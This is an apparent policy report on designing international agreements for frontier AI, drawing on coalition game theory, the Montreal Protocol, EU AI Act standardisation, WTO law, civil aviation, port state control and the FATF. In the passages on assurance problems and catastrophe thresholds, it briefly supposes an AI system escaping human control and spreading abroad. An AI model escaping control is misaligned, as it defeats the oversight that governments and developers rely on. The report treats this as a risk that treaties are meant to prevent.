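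When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups under the single-vote rule tried the link, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Groups under the threshold rule took longer to start, but three-quarters eventually tried it and succeeded. Early failure was also hard to reverse. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination failed under the single-vote rule, the group kept failing or gave up on the link. The behavior of students playing for tokens is weak evidence of how governments would act, but the result is a reason to delay penalties until enough states have committed.

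A threshold that lets some states stay out can cause resentment. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, another laboratory experiment, membership requirements worked very well when the best outcome needed every player. When it needed only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions. The paper suggests they may have done this because they felt free riding was unfair.

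The length of an agreement can also encourage states to join. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models countries that invest less in clean technology because they expect the next round of talks to demand more from those that have invested. A long agreement avoids this problem, but in the model only large coalitions commit to one. A state may therefore join because the others would sign only a short agreement without it. This threat is more credible than a threat to dissolve the coalition, because the members only have to choose a shorter period to carry it out.

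### Standards that spread by themselves

The benefits of a common standard can grow with every adopter. Suppose that ten states are considering a shared testing method that costs each state 4.5 to adopt and gives each adopter a benefit of 1 for every other state that uses it. Once five states have adopted it, the standard spreads by itself, because each remaining state would receive at least 5 for a cost of 4.5. When all ten use it, each is better off by 4.5.

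Starting a coalition is difficult because the first five adopters have only four partners each, so each loses 0.5 until others follow. A treaty that takes effect only once six states have joined would remove that loss, as would six states agreeing to adopt on the same day. A rich state could also compensate the first five, whose combined loss is only 2.5.

A standard that spreads easily may not hold a coalition together on harder matters. Even if the ten states could bar a defector from using their testing method, the defector would lose only 4.5 and would gain 31.5 by reducing its safety effort. The standard helps more if states can't use it without making the safety effort. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of oil tankers, where coastal states had reason to close their ports to ships that did not meet a new design standard.

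### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined a penalty with a threshold. *Article 4*, in the original text published by the UN Environment Programme, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Parties also had to ban listed products containing the chemicals, unless they objected to the list, and consider restricting products made with them. They could exempt a non-party if they found that it fully complied and had reported its data, so the ban was aimed at free riders rather than all non-parties.

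UNEP's *Article 16* set the threshold for bringing the Montreal Protocol into force at eleven ratifications by states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The consumption test meant that most of the market was covered before the trade ban began. A count of states alone could have brought the treaty into force among countries that hardly used the chemicals. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

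As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer countries to trade with, and staying out became less attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study by Ulrich Wagner which found that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify. This is better evidence that the restriction drew countries in than the treaty's large membership, which could also have come from growing alarm about the ozone layer.

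The threat was believable because the parties had their own reasons to carry it out. If they cut production while outsiders did not, factories would move abroad and the chemicals would still reach the atmosphere. A trade ban prevented this. Barrett reports that the parties also used the prospect of trade restrictions when Russia threatened not to comply, and that they never needed to restrict products made with the chemicals.

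Rich countries offered money as well as threatening sanctions. India was planning to expand its use of the chemicals and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The protocol created a way for wealthy countries to help poorer ones with the costs and share replacement technology. In Barrett's view, these payments also helped make the threat of sanctions fair, because a country may harm the environment without having any interest of its own in protecting it.

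The ozone treaty is encouraging for AI, but the chemicals were easier to control because customs officers could identify them and manufacturers could sell replacements. An equivalent AI treaty would need a threshold for taking effect, based on something like computing power. If countries with two-thirds of the power in the largest AI supercomputers had to join, the treaty could not take effect without the United States, which has about three-quarters of it. The United States could also meet that threshold alone, so the treaty would need a separate condition to bring in China.

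### Where advanced AI departs from the model

The concentration of frontier development in two countries helps in one respect. In a world of two identical states, each would get a payoff of 2 by cooperating and 1.5 if either left, so neither would want to leave. Barrett stresses that free riding among three or more states is a very different problem from a dispute between two. A deal between the United States and China might therefore need no outside penalty if they cared only about safety.

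But the two are not identical, because AI also has benefits that are partly rivalrous, so one state's gain can be another's loss. A government that goes ahead while its rival holds back may win customers and a military advantage. In the two-state example, an advantage worth more than 0.5 would break the agreement. In a larger coalition, the penalty for leaving would have to outweigh this advantage as well as the ordinary gain from free riding.

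A coalition's size can also be a poor measure of how much it restrains AI development, because states differ in how much they contribute. Grabisch and colleagues cite work in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common goal. The 20 countries behind the Call for Control include neither the United States nor China, though the group may still influence both.

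In the model, effort also adds up, so nine careful states still protect the tenth. For some AI risks, one careless state could undo the work of the rest, for example by losing control of a system that then spreads abroad. Suppose safety depends on the state that does least, and full cooperation is still worth 50 to each state. A state that reduced its effort to the level it would choose alone would cut its own payoff to 9.5, so it has no reason to free ride. The nine careful states would get −40 each, because they would have made the full effort without receiving the protection. Among governments that agree about the danger, this is an assurance problem, so reliable information matters more than penalties.

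Barrett reaches a similar result for climate catastrophes. If countries know exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster, and the disaster is bad enough, a treaty can keep every country in because any that left would bring the disaster on itself. In his example of twenty countries, preventing the disaster is worthwhile if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but countries keep to the pollution limit voluntarily only if each would otherwise lose at least 420.5.

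Uncertainty about the size of the disaster makes little difference to this result, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually destroys it. Each country can then tell itself that a little more pollution will probably be safe, and the free-rider problem returns. AI has the same uncertainty, since nobody knows at what level of capability a model would escape control. A test that located that level much more precisely could make governments more willing to hold back, even without a new penalty.

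## How law gives standards force and standards keep law current

A detailed treaty is slow to update, while a technical standard is easier to revise but binds nobody by itself. Lawyers usually solve this by stating the duty in law and describing how to meet it in a technical standard, which experts can revise without amending the law. For example, a building law can require safe wiring and leave the thickness of the cables to a standard.

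Whether a revision to a standard changes the law depends on how the law refers to the standard. A dated reference names one edition, so a later edition has no legal effect until a public authority adopts it. An open reference covers whatever edition is current, so the experts who revise the standard also change the law. This keeps the law more up to date than a dated reference would, but leaves governments with less control.

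### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described this procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission first sends a formal request to a recognised standards organisation. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write the draft, and outsiders can comment during a public enquiry. Seven Commission officials observe the work and explain what the law requires, but they have no vote and do not help write the draft.

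The Commission then reviews the finished standard. It checks, for instance, that other testers could reproduce the tests and that the wording doesn't allow arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that a company following the cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the company does not comply. A company may demonstrate compliance in another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself. Most companies therefore have a good reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

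The reference is dated, so a new edition needs a new citation. The experts can propose an update at any time, but the Commission decides whether it has legal effect. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### The AI Act's late standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. (A presentation published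 by the Council of the EU gives the second deadline as August 2026.)

Part of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. The Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. It also decided that the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not cover quality management, one of the ten areas. In that standard, "risk" mainly means risk to an organisation's own objectives, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights.

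CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures the two organisations took in October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October. The citation came three years and five months after the request, when the other standards were still unfinished.

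Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Lawmakers' reasons included the late standards and member states' delay in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

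JTC 21's delay helped postpone a law, which the committee has no power to do itself. Companies could in principle have complied without a standard, since the duties were already in the Act. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to. It preferred to keep supporting the committee and perhaps issue guidance.

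In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the Omnibus only bought time. The committee may well need that time, but the later start date also lets more systems qualify for a lasting exemption. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

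### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers frontier models, which fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. It relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for the most advanced models.

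Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's list, which it updates, names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but the Commission lists it among the companies that signed a separate code in 2026 on marking AI-generated content.

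A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties, but it gets no presumption of conformity, so the incentive to sign is less formal. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a binding act, on the reasoning that their legal effect is limited anyway.

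Chatham House calls the Code highly contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The American administration has applied such pressure by accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But a company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act, whereas a company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments had no duties under them. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

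The Code suggests that for frontier AI it may be worth accepting a weaker legal effect to get the work done sooner. The experts wrote it in less time than the length of JTC 21's delay past its first deadline on quality management. The Code would be even more useful if the Commission used it as the draft for a formal standard, because developers could then gain the presumption of conformity by doing what many of them have already agreed to do.

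### World trade law

World trade law has a similar presumption, but it protects governments instead of companies. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and covers their mandatory rules on products. Under Article 2.4, governments must base these rules on the relevant international standard, if there is one, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a rule follows the international standard and serves a listed aim such as safety or national security, WTO judges must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complaining state can try to rebut the presumption and can still argue that the rule discriminates against its goods.

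Peru won a case against the EU under Article 2.4 in 2002. The EU let traders use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed the name for other species, including Peru's, if the label added a word such as "Pacific". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its rule on the standard. The EU's rule was older than the WTO, but the judges held that the duty applies to existing rules as well as new ones. A government may therefore have to revisit an old regulation when an international body publishes a new standard.

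The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to all WTO members. A dolphin conservation programme did not qualify because new states could join only by invitation.

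ISO and IEC would probably pass the test, but a closed coalition of democracies would not, however good its methods were. Such a coalition could write a method, use it at home and then submit it to ISO, much as Singapore has done with its testing tools. But it would have to wait for the protection of Article 2.5, and other countries could change the text.

It is also unclear how much of frontier AI the agreement covers. A robot with a model inside it is a product, but a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers is more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services has no equivalent of the presumption in Article 2.5 and only requires members to take account of international standards when they judge certain complaints. Model weights that a customer downloads are harder to classify, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether files sent electronically are goods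 or services. A model that a company trains and uses only internally may involve no trade. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, which suggests it expected the agreement to cover at least part of the Act.

Trade law therefore gives the strongest support to standards for AI in physical products, and much less to standards for the models that worry governments most. Even where the agreement applies, a government that loses a case can leave the ruling unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

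### Civil aviation

The 1944 Chicago Convention comes closest to a treaty whose technical rules update automatically. It sets general duties for states and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, to write the detailed standards. These fill 19 annexes, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation.

Amending the convention itself is slow. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, states agreed within a year to add an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, but the amendment did not enter into force until 1998. The annexes change faster. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, and by November 2015 ICAO had adopted a standard under which airlines track their aircraft over the oceans every 15 minutes. Airlines had until November 2018 to comply.

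Expert panels draft a new standard, and ICAO asks all member states for comments. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 elected states, then adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The process usually takes about two years. The standard takes effect about three months after adoption unless a majority of all ICAO's members register disapproval, so a state that does nothing has in effect agreed. Shipping treaties use a similar rule.

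A state doesn't have to follow a standard that it finds impracticable or disagrees with. But Article 38 of the convention requires it to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO then informs the other members. If the standard is an amendment, the state has 60 days to do this. Filing a difference is common, and the United States publishes a long list of its own. The exception is airspace over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply without differences.

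ICAO members must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An airline from a country with weaker rules may therefore lose permission to land elsewhere.

States do not always report their differences, so since 1999 ICAO has also audited whether each country's aviation authority has the laws, staff and inspectors to apply the standards. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified airlines. ICAO could not ground Thai airlines, but Japan and South Korea stopped them from adding routes, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

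*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states for AI in a similar way. But aviation had an advantage that AI lacks, because an airline needs permission to land and officials can see the aircraft arrive. Border officials can't keep a model's weights out of a country once someone has published them.

### A test method revised every six months

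Suppose forty states sign a treaty on frontier AI. One article forbids developers to release a model until it passes a test of how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. An annex, rather than the article itself, describes the test, and a council of 12 elected parties can revise the annex every six months under rules like ICAO's.

| Month | Step | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Government AI institutes draft a revision and try it on existing models | The institutes, by delivering late |
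| 3 | The council adopts it with at least eight of 12 votes | Any five council members |
| 3 to 6 | Parties can register disapproval or file a difference | 21 of the 40 parties |
| 6 | The new method applies | A national regulator that has not adopted it, but only at home |

No single state can block a revision for everyone. If the institutes are late or the council is divided, the previous method stays in force, so the duty always has a test. This requires the states to attach a working first version of the method when they sign. The EU had no earlier edition to fall back on, which is partly why its law was delayed when the standard was late.

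A state that dislikes the revision can vote against it if it has a council seat, or try to persuade 20 others to join it in disapproving. If that fails, it can file a difference and keep using the old method. The other parties could then refuse to accept its test results and require its developers to take the new test before selling to their citizens. As a last resort, the state could leave the treaty. To limit the damage from filed differences, the treaty could allow them for the test method but not for the duty to test.

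These safeguards work poorly if the dissenting states are the United States and China. The revision would still take effect for the other 38 parties, but most frontier development would continue under the old method. The council might do better to adopt a weaker revision that both would use. For this reason, some treaties would give the two a formal veto, though this could prevent the test from being updated.

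A revision that looks technical can also change what the law forbids. Suppose the treaty bars the release of any model that solves more than 20% of a set of laboratory problems. A model scores 17% in the spring, then 26% under the autumn method, which lets testers give it better tools. Releasing the model would now be illegal, even though the experts have not changed the limit. To handle this, the council could have the institutes run both methods on the same set of models, and could vote separately on whether to adjust the limit. This would let experts decide how to measure the danger while leaving governments to decide how much of it to accept.

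Six months is a demanding schedule, four times as fast as ICAO's usual process and faster than even ISO's shortest route. The parties could leave the stable parts to ISO and keep the questions and tools in the treaty's annex. A government that turned away an untested model could then claim WTO protection more confidently for the ISO part than for the annex, unless the treaty body was open to all WTO members.

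### Private authors, closed texts and automatic updates

Under this division of labour, unelected people write rules with legal force. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about Irish building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. But the Commission maintains that standard-setting is a private activity, and that the Commission cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal aims and the standards organisations followed the procedure.

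The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. That is some evidence against the complaint, but a head count does not show who has the most influence over a draft. Outsiders also cannot check the figures, because the committee's platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

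In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards in a meaningful way, but encouraged it to press the standards organisations for more transparency. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be an easy first step.

Charging for standards is harder to defend once they have legal force. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system should not have to buy the rules that the system's maker followed. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards that are part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose these standards once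 it has cited them, but not while they are drafts, when public criticism could still change the text. If the texts were free, governments would probably have to replace the standards bodies' lost income.

Some legal systems do not allow automatic updates. When an American federal agency refers to a private standard in a regulation, the reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. To adopt a new edition, the agency has to amend the regulation, normally after inviting public comments, a process that often takes more than a year. In the six-month example, the United States could ratify the treaty in good faith and still be enforcing a test method several editions old. Congress could avoid this by writing a different procedure into the law that implements the treaty, but it would have to let an international council set requirements for American companies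 twice a year.

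## Two regimes that use all three: ship safety and money laundering

Civil aviation combines a treaty with technical standards. The regimes for ship safety and money laundering add a coalition of states that can deny outsiders something they need, such as access to ports or dollar payments. Both have operated for more than 35 years, and their failures and successes are well documented.

### Shipping treaties and tacit acceptance

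Governments wrote the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) after the Titanic sank. The current version, from 1974, covers matters such as construction, fire protection and lifeboats. A companion treaty, MARPOL, limits pollution from ships. Both mainly bind flag states (the countries whose flags ships fly), which must inspect and certify their own fleets. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, hosts the talks on new rules but cannot enforce them.

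Amendments to SOLAS used to need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the previous version of the treaty six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. The 1974 treaty introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change to most of the technical annexes takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

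The tonnage test gives large ship registries extra influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have a little under half of the world's tonnage, so they could block an amendment with the help of one or two other states. If an AI treaty used computing power in the same way, the United States on its own could block any amendment.

A state can also exempt itself from a treaty rule. According to MarineLink's *U.S. Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (2002), the United States told the IMO that a revised MARPOL rule on tankers would not bind it without its express approval, because the rule differed from American law.

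Tacit acceptance has not helped with a much more expensive rule, the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships for using fuel that causes too much warming. IMO members approved the draft in April 2025 and met in October to decide whether to adopt it. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that tacit acceptance had been the norm for such amendments for 50 years. The United States proposed requiring each state to opt in instead. It had already threatened the plan's supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, according to Wittels's *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change* (2025). Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn, and the meeting was suspended for a year without a vote on the procedure.

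The talks failed again in December 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) describes the result as a three-page outline with no legal text. It also cites a report that a senior American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says ships would not have to comply before 2030.

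Tacit acceptance brings a rule into force sooner after states adopt it, but they still have to adopt it. The American threats show that a government with valuable ports can use them to oppose an international rule as well as to enforce one.

### Private inspectors

SOLAS leaves much of the engineering to classification societies, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register and Norway's DNV. They write detailed rules for hulls and machinery, and they survey ships to check compliance. SOLAS requires a ship's structure to meet the rules of a society that its flag state recognises, so these private standards have legal force. Many flag states also authorise the societies to issue treaty certificates on their behalf.

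One classification society may write the rules, inspect the ship and sign its certificate, while the shipowner pays the bill. An owner who dislikes the result can look for a more lenient society. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke apart off Brittany while holding a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA. French courts convicted RINA and the oil company Total of causing pollution, and the country's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

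Companies that AI developers pay to test their models have a similar conflict of interest. Shipping reduces the problem by having a second inspector, who works for a foreign government, check the same ship.

### The Paris Memorandum

A flag state earns fees from the ships on its register, but an oil spill from one of them usually pollutes another country's coast. Some countries attract foreign owners with low taxes and light supervision, and critics call their registers flags of convenience. Coastal states have a stronger interest in safety, and SOLAS and MARPOL let them inspect foreign ships in their ports.

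Several European authorities agreed in 1978 to cooperate on these inspections. That March, the supertanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany. The public outcry led to a broader agreement, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding* by IAPH, an association of ports. Fourteen European countries signed the agreement in January 1982. The group, which calls itself the Paris MoU, now has 27 active members, including Canada (Paris MoU, 2026). It suspended Russia in 2022.

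The Paris Memorandum is an agreement between maritime authorities and doesn't set safety rules of its own. Its members check foreign ships against treaties that already exist. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) sets out how this works:

- A shared database gives every ship a risk profile based on details such as its age, flag, classification society and past inspections. High-risk ships face inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships can go two years or more without one.
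- Inspectors must have no commercial interest in the port or the ship, and they cannot work for a classification society.
- If inspectors find a clear hazard, they normally detain the ship until the owner removes it. The owner pays for the inspection and can appeal, but the ship stays in port in the meantime.
- A ship from a poorly performing flag that members detain more than twice within two or three years loses access to all their ports for at least three months. A second ban lasts at least a year.

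A shipowner gains little by registering a ship in a country that hasn't joined the treaties. MARPOL and several other conventions require parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment", according to RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties*. A tanker from a country that never joined MARPOL therefore has to meet the same requirements in Rotterdam as a Dutch one. Tokyo MOU's *Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region* contains the same rule. It also forbids members to demand more of foreign ships than of their own, which makes it harder to use safety as an excuse for protectionism.

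### What the inspectors find

According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one deficiency in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, and issued 19 bans. The detention rate had fallen from nearly 3.9% in 2016 and 2017 to about 3% in 2019. The group could not trace the recent rise to any single type of defect.

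Other regions run similar systems. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* counts a record 35,546 inspections. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 8,999 safety examinations and a detention rate of 0.85%. Each authority selects ships and decides on detentions in its own way, so the American rate doesn't prove that ships visiting the United States are safer.

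The Paris group also ranks flags by their inspection results over three years. It compares each flag's detentions with a 7% detention rate, allowing for chance. A flag with 100 inspections goes on the black list if it has at least 12 detentions and on the white list if it has at most two. Flags in between are grey. The latest ranking has 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
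|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama has a slightly higher detention rate than Sierra Leone but ranks better, because thousands of inspections allow the group to be confident that Panama's true rate is below 7%. It cannot be as confident about Sierra Leone. The 7% threshold is lenient because it is well above the average for all ships, so a flag on the white list is not among the worst but may still perform worse than average.

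Only ships from white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk and face fewer inspections, which gives owners a reason to choose a better-ranked flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which all grew as flags of convenience, are now on the white list.

The group also ranks classification societies. Over the same three years, it held DNV responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, RINA for 25 in 6,878, and the small societies it lists together as "other" for 35 in 342. The ranking gives established societies a reputation to protect, but an owner can still find a society with very low standards.

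Inspections also seem to improve individual ships. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) analysed 4,080 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships had 63% fewer reported deficiencies at their next inspection. Fewer reported deficiencies are only indirect evidence of fewer accidents, but they are better evidence than a flag state's promise to comply.

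The IMO also audits governments. It announced in August that it had audited 168 member states since audits became mandatory in 2016 (IMO, 2026). Each audit cycle takes about ten years, so these audits are much too infrequent to replace port inspections.

### How double hulls became normal

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring new tankers trading with the United States to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull would not necessarily release the cargo. The law also set dates for phasing out older ships.

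The United States took the idea to the IMO in November 1990, three months after the law passed. IMO members added a similar requirement to MARPOL in 1992. According to MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*, the MARPOL requirement covered tankers ordered from July 1993, three years after the American cut-off date. MARPOL also allowed an alternative design with an extra deck across the cargo tanks, but American law did not, and hardly any owner wanted to pay for a tanker that could not call at American ports.

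A tanker can work for 25 years and change routes many times, so a buyer in 1992 had to consider which ports might refuse it in 2010. Each port that began to require double hulls made a single-hulled ship less useful and harder to resell, even for owners who had no plans to visit the United States. This is the tipping mechanism from the model of coalitions, with the ship's design as the standard that spreads. European governments then pushed for faster phase-outs after the Erika and Prestige spills. A study from the National Academies Press describes double hulls as the industry standard. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) reports that the last single-hull tankers lost access to American waters on 1 January 2015.

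The design clearly spread, but it is harder to tell how much it improved safety. A National Academies Press report found it difficult to separate the law's effect from those of other changes in the same period, such as stricter port inspections and surveys.

### Ships that avoid the ports

Port inspections miss ships that don't call at participating ports. The shadow fleet consists of tankers, often old and with obscure owners, that carry oil from sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran. Some fly the flag of a country that has never registered them. The Paris MoU warns that such ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. The EU had banned about 600 of these tankers from its ports by the end of 2025, but a tanker sailing from Russia to India doesn't need to stop at an EU port.

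Coastal states have less authority over ships that only pass by. In December 2024 Finnish officers boarded the tanker Eagle S, which they suspected of cutting a power cable with its anchor, and brought it into Finnish waters. Inspectors found 32 deficiencies and detained the ship. A Finnish court later dismissed the criminal case because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters.

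The shadow fleet exists because some large buyers and sellers of oil do not take part in the sanctions. A coalition loses much of the leverage its ports provide once its opponents have enough ports to trade with one another.

### The Financial Action Task Force

A country that lets criminals open anonymous accounts can profit from them while other countries suffer the crimes. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) with the European Commission and eight other countries. A year later it published forty recommendations against money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money). They require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

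More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the FATF's recommendations, even though the recommendations are not legally binding and no treaty created the FATF. Most committed through regional bodies that use the same methods as the FATF.

UN treaties and resolutions provide the legal basis. A 1988 convention requires its parties to make laundering drug money a crime, and a 2000 convention extends this to the proceeds of other serious crimes. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, the Security Council ordered all states to freeze terrorists' assets. In 2005 the Council "strongly urged" states to apply the FATF's recommendations, which gave them political support without making them binding. One recommendation is that countries join the UN conventions, so the FATF uses a voluntary standard to get states to accept binding law.

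The FATF's members check one another through mutual evaluations. Experts from other governments study a country's laws, visit the country and grade how well its laws match the FATF's recommendations. Since 2013 they have also graded 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. A country with poor grades normally gets a year to improve before the FATF considers adding it to its grey list, which comes with an action plan and closer monitoring. For countries on its black list, the FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

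South Africa went through most of this process, starting with a poor evaluation in 2021. Parliament amended five laws in December 2022, but the FATF put the country on the grey list two months later because it still investigated and prosecuted too few cases. South Africa then completed a 22-point action plan and left the list in October 2025.

The lists matter because most banks outside the United States make dollar payments through accounts at American banks, which can close those accounts if the risk looks too high. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed barring ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, from such accounts because it suspected large-scale money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks, while the rule was still only a proposal, the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing.

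### What the lists achieve

The grey list carries no formal penalty, but investors and banks may react to it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used data from the bank messaging network SWIFT and found that listed countries received up to 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

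However, *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of the FATF's earlier blacklist on bank flows. These studies cover different lists, periods and kinds of transaction, so they do not directly contradict each other. The estimate of 7.6% of GDP is very large, and part of it may reflect the problems that led to the listing, which would have worried investors anyway. The evidence supports a cost to some countries from being listed, but not a reliable figure for all of them.

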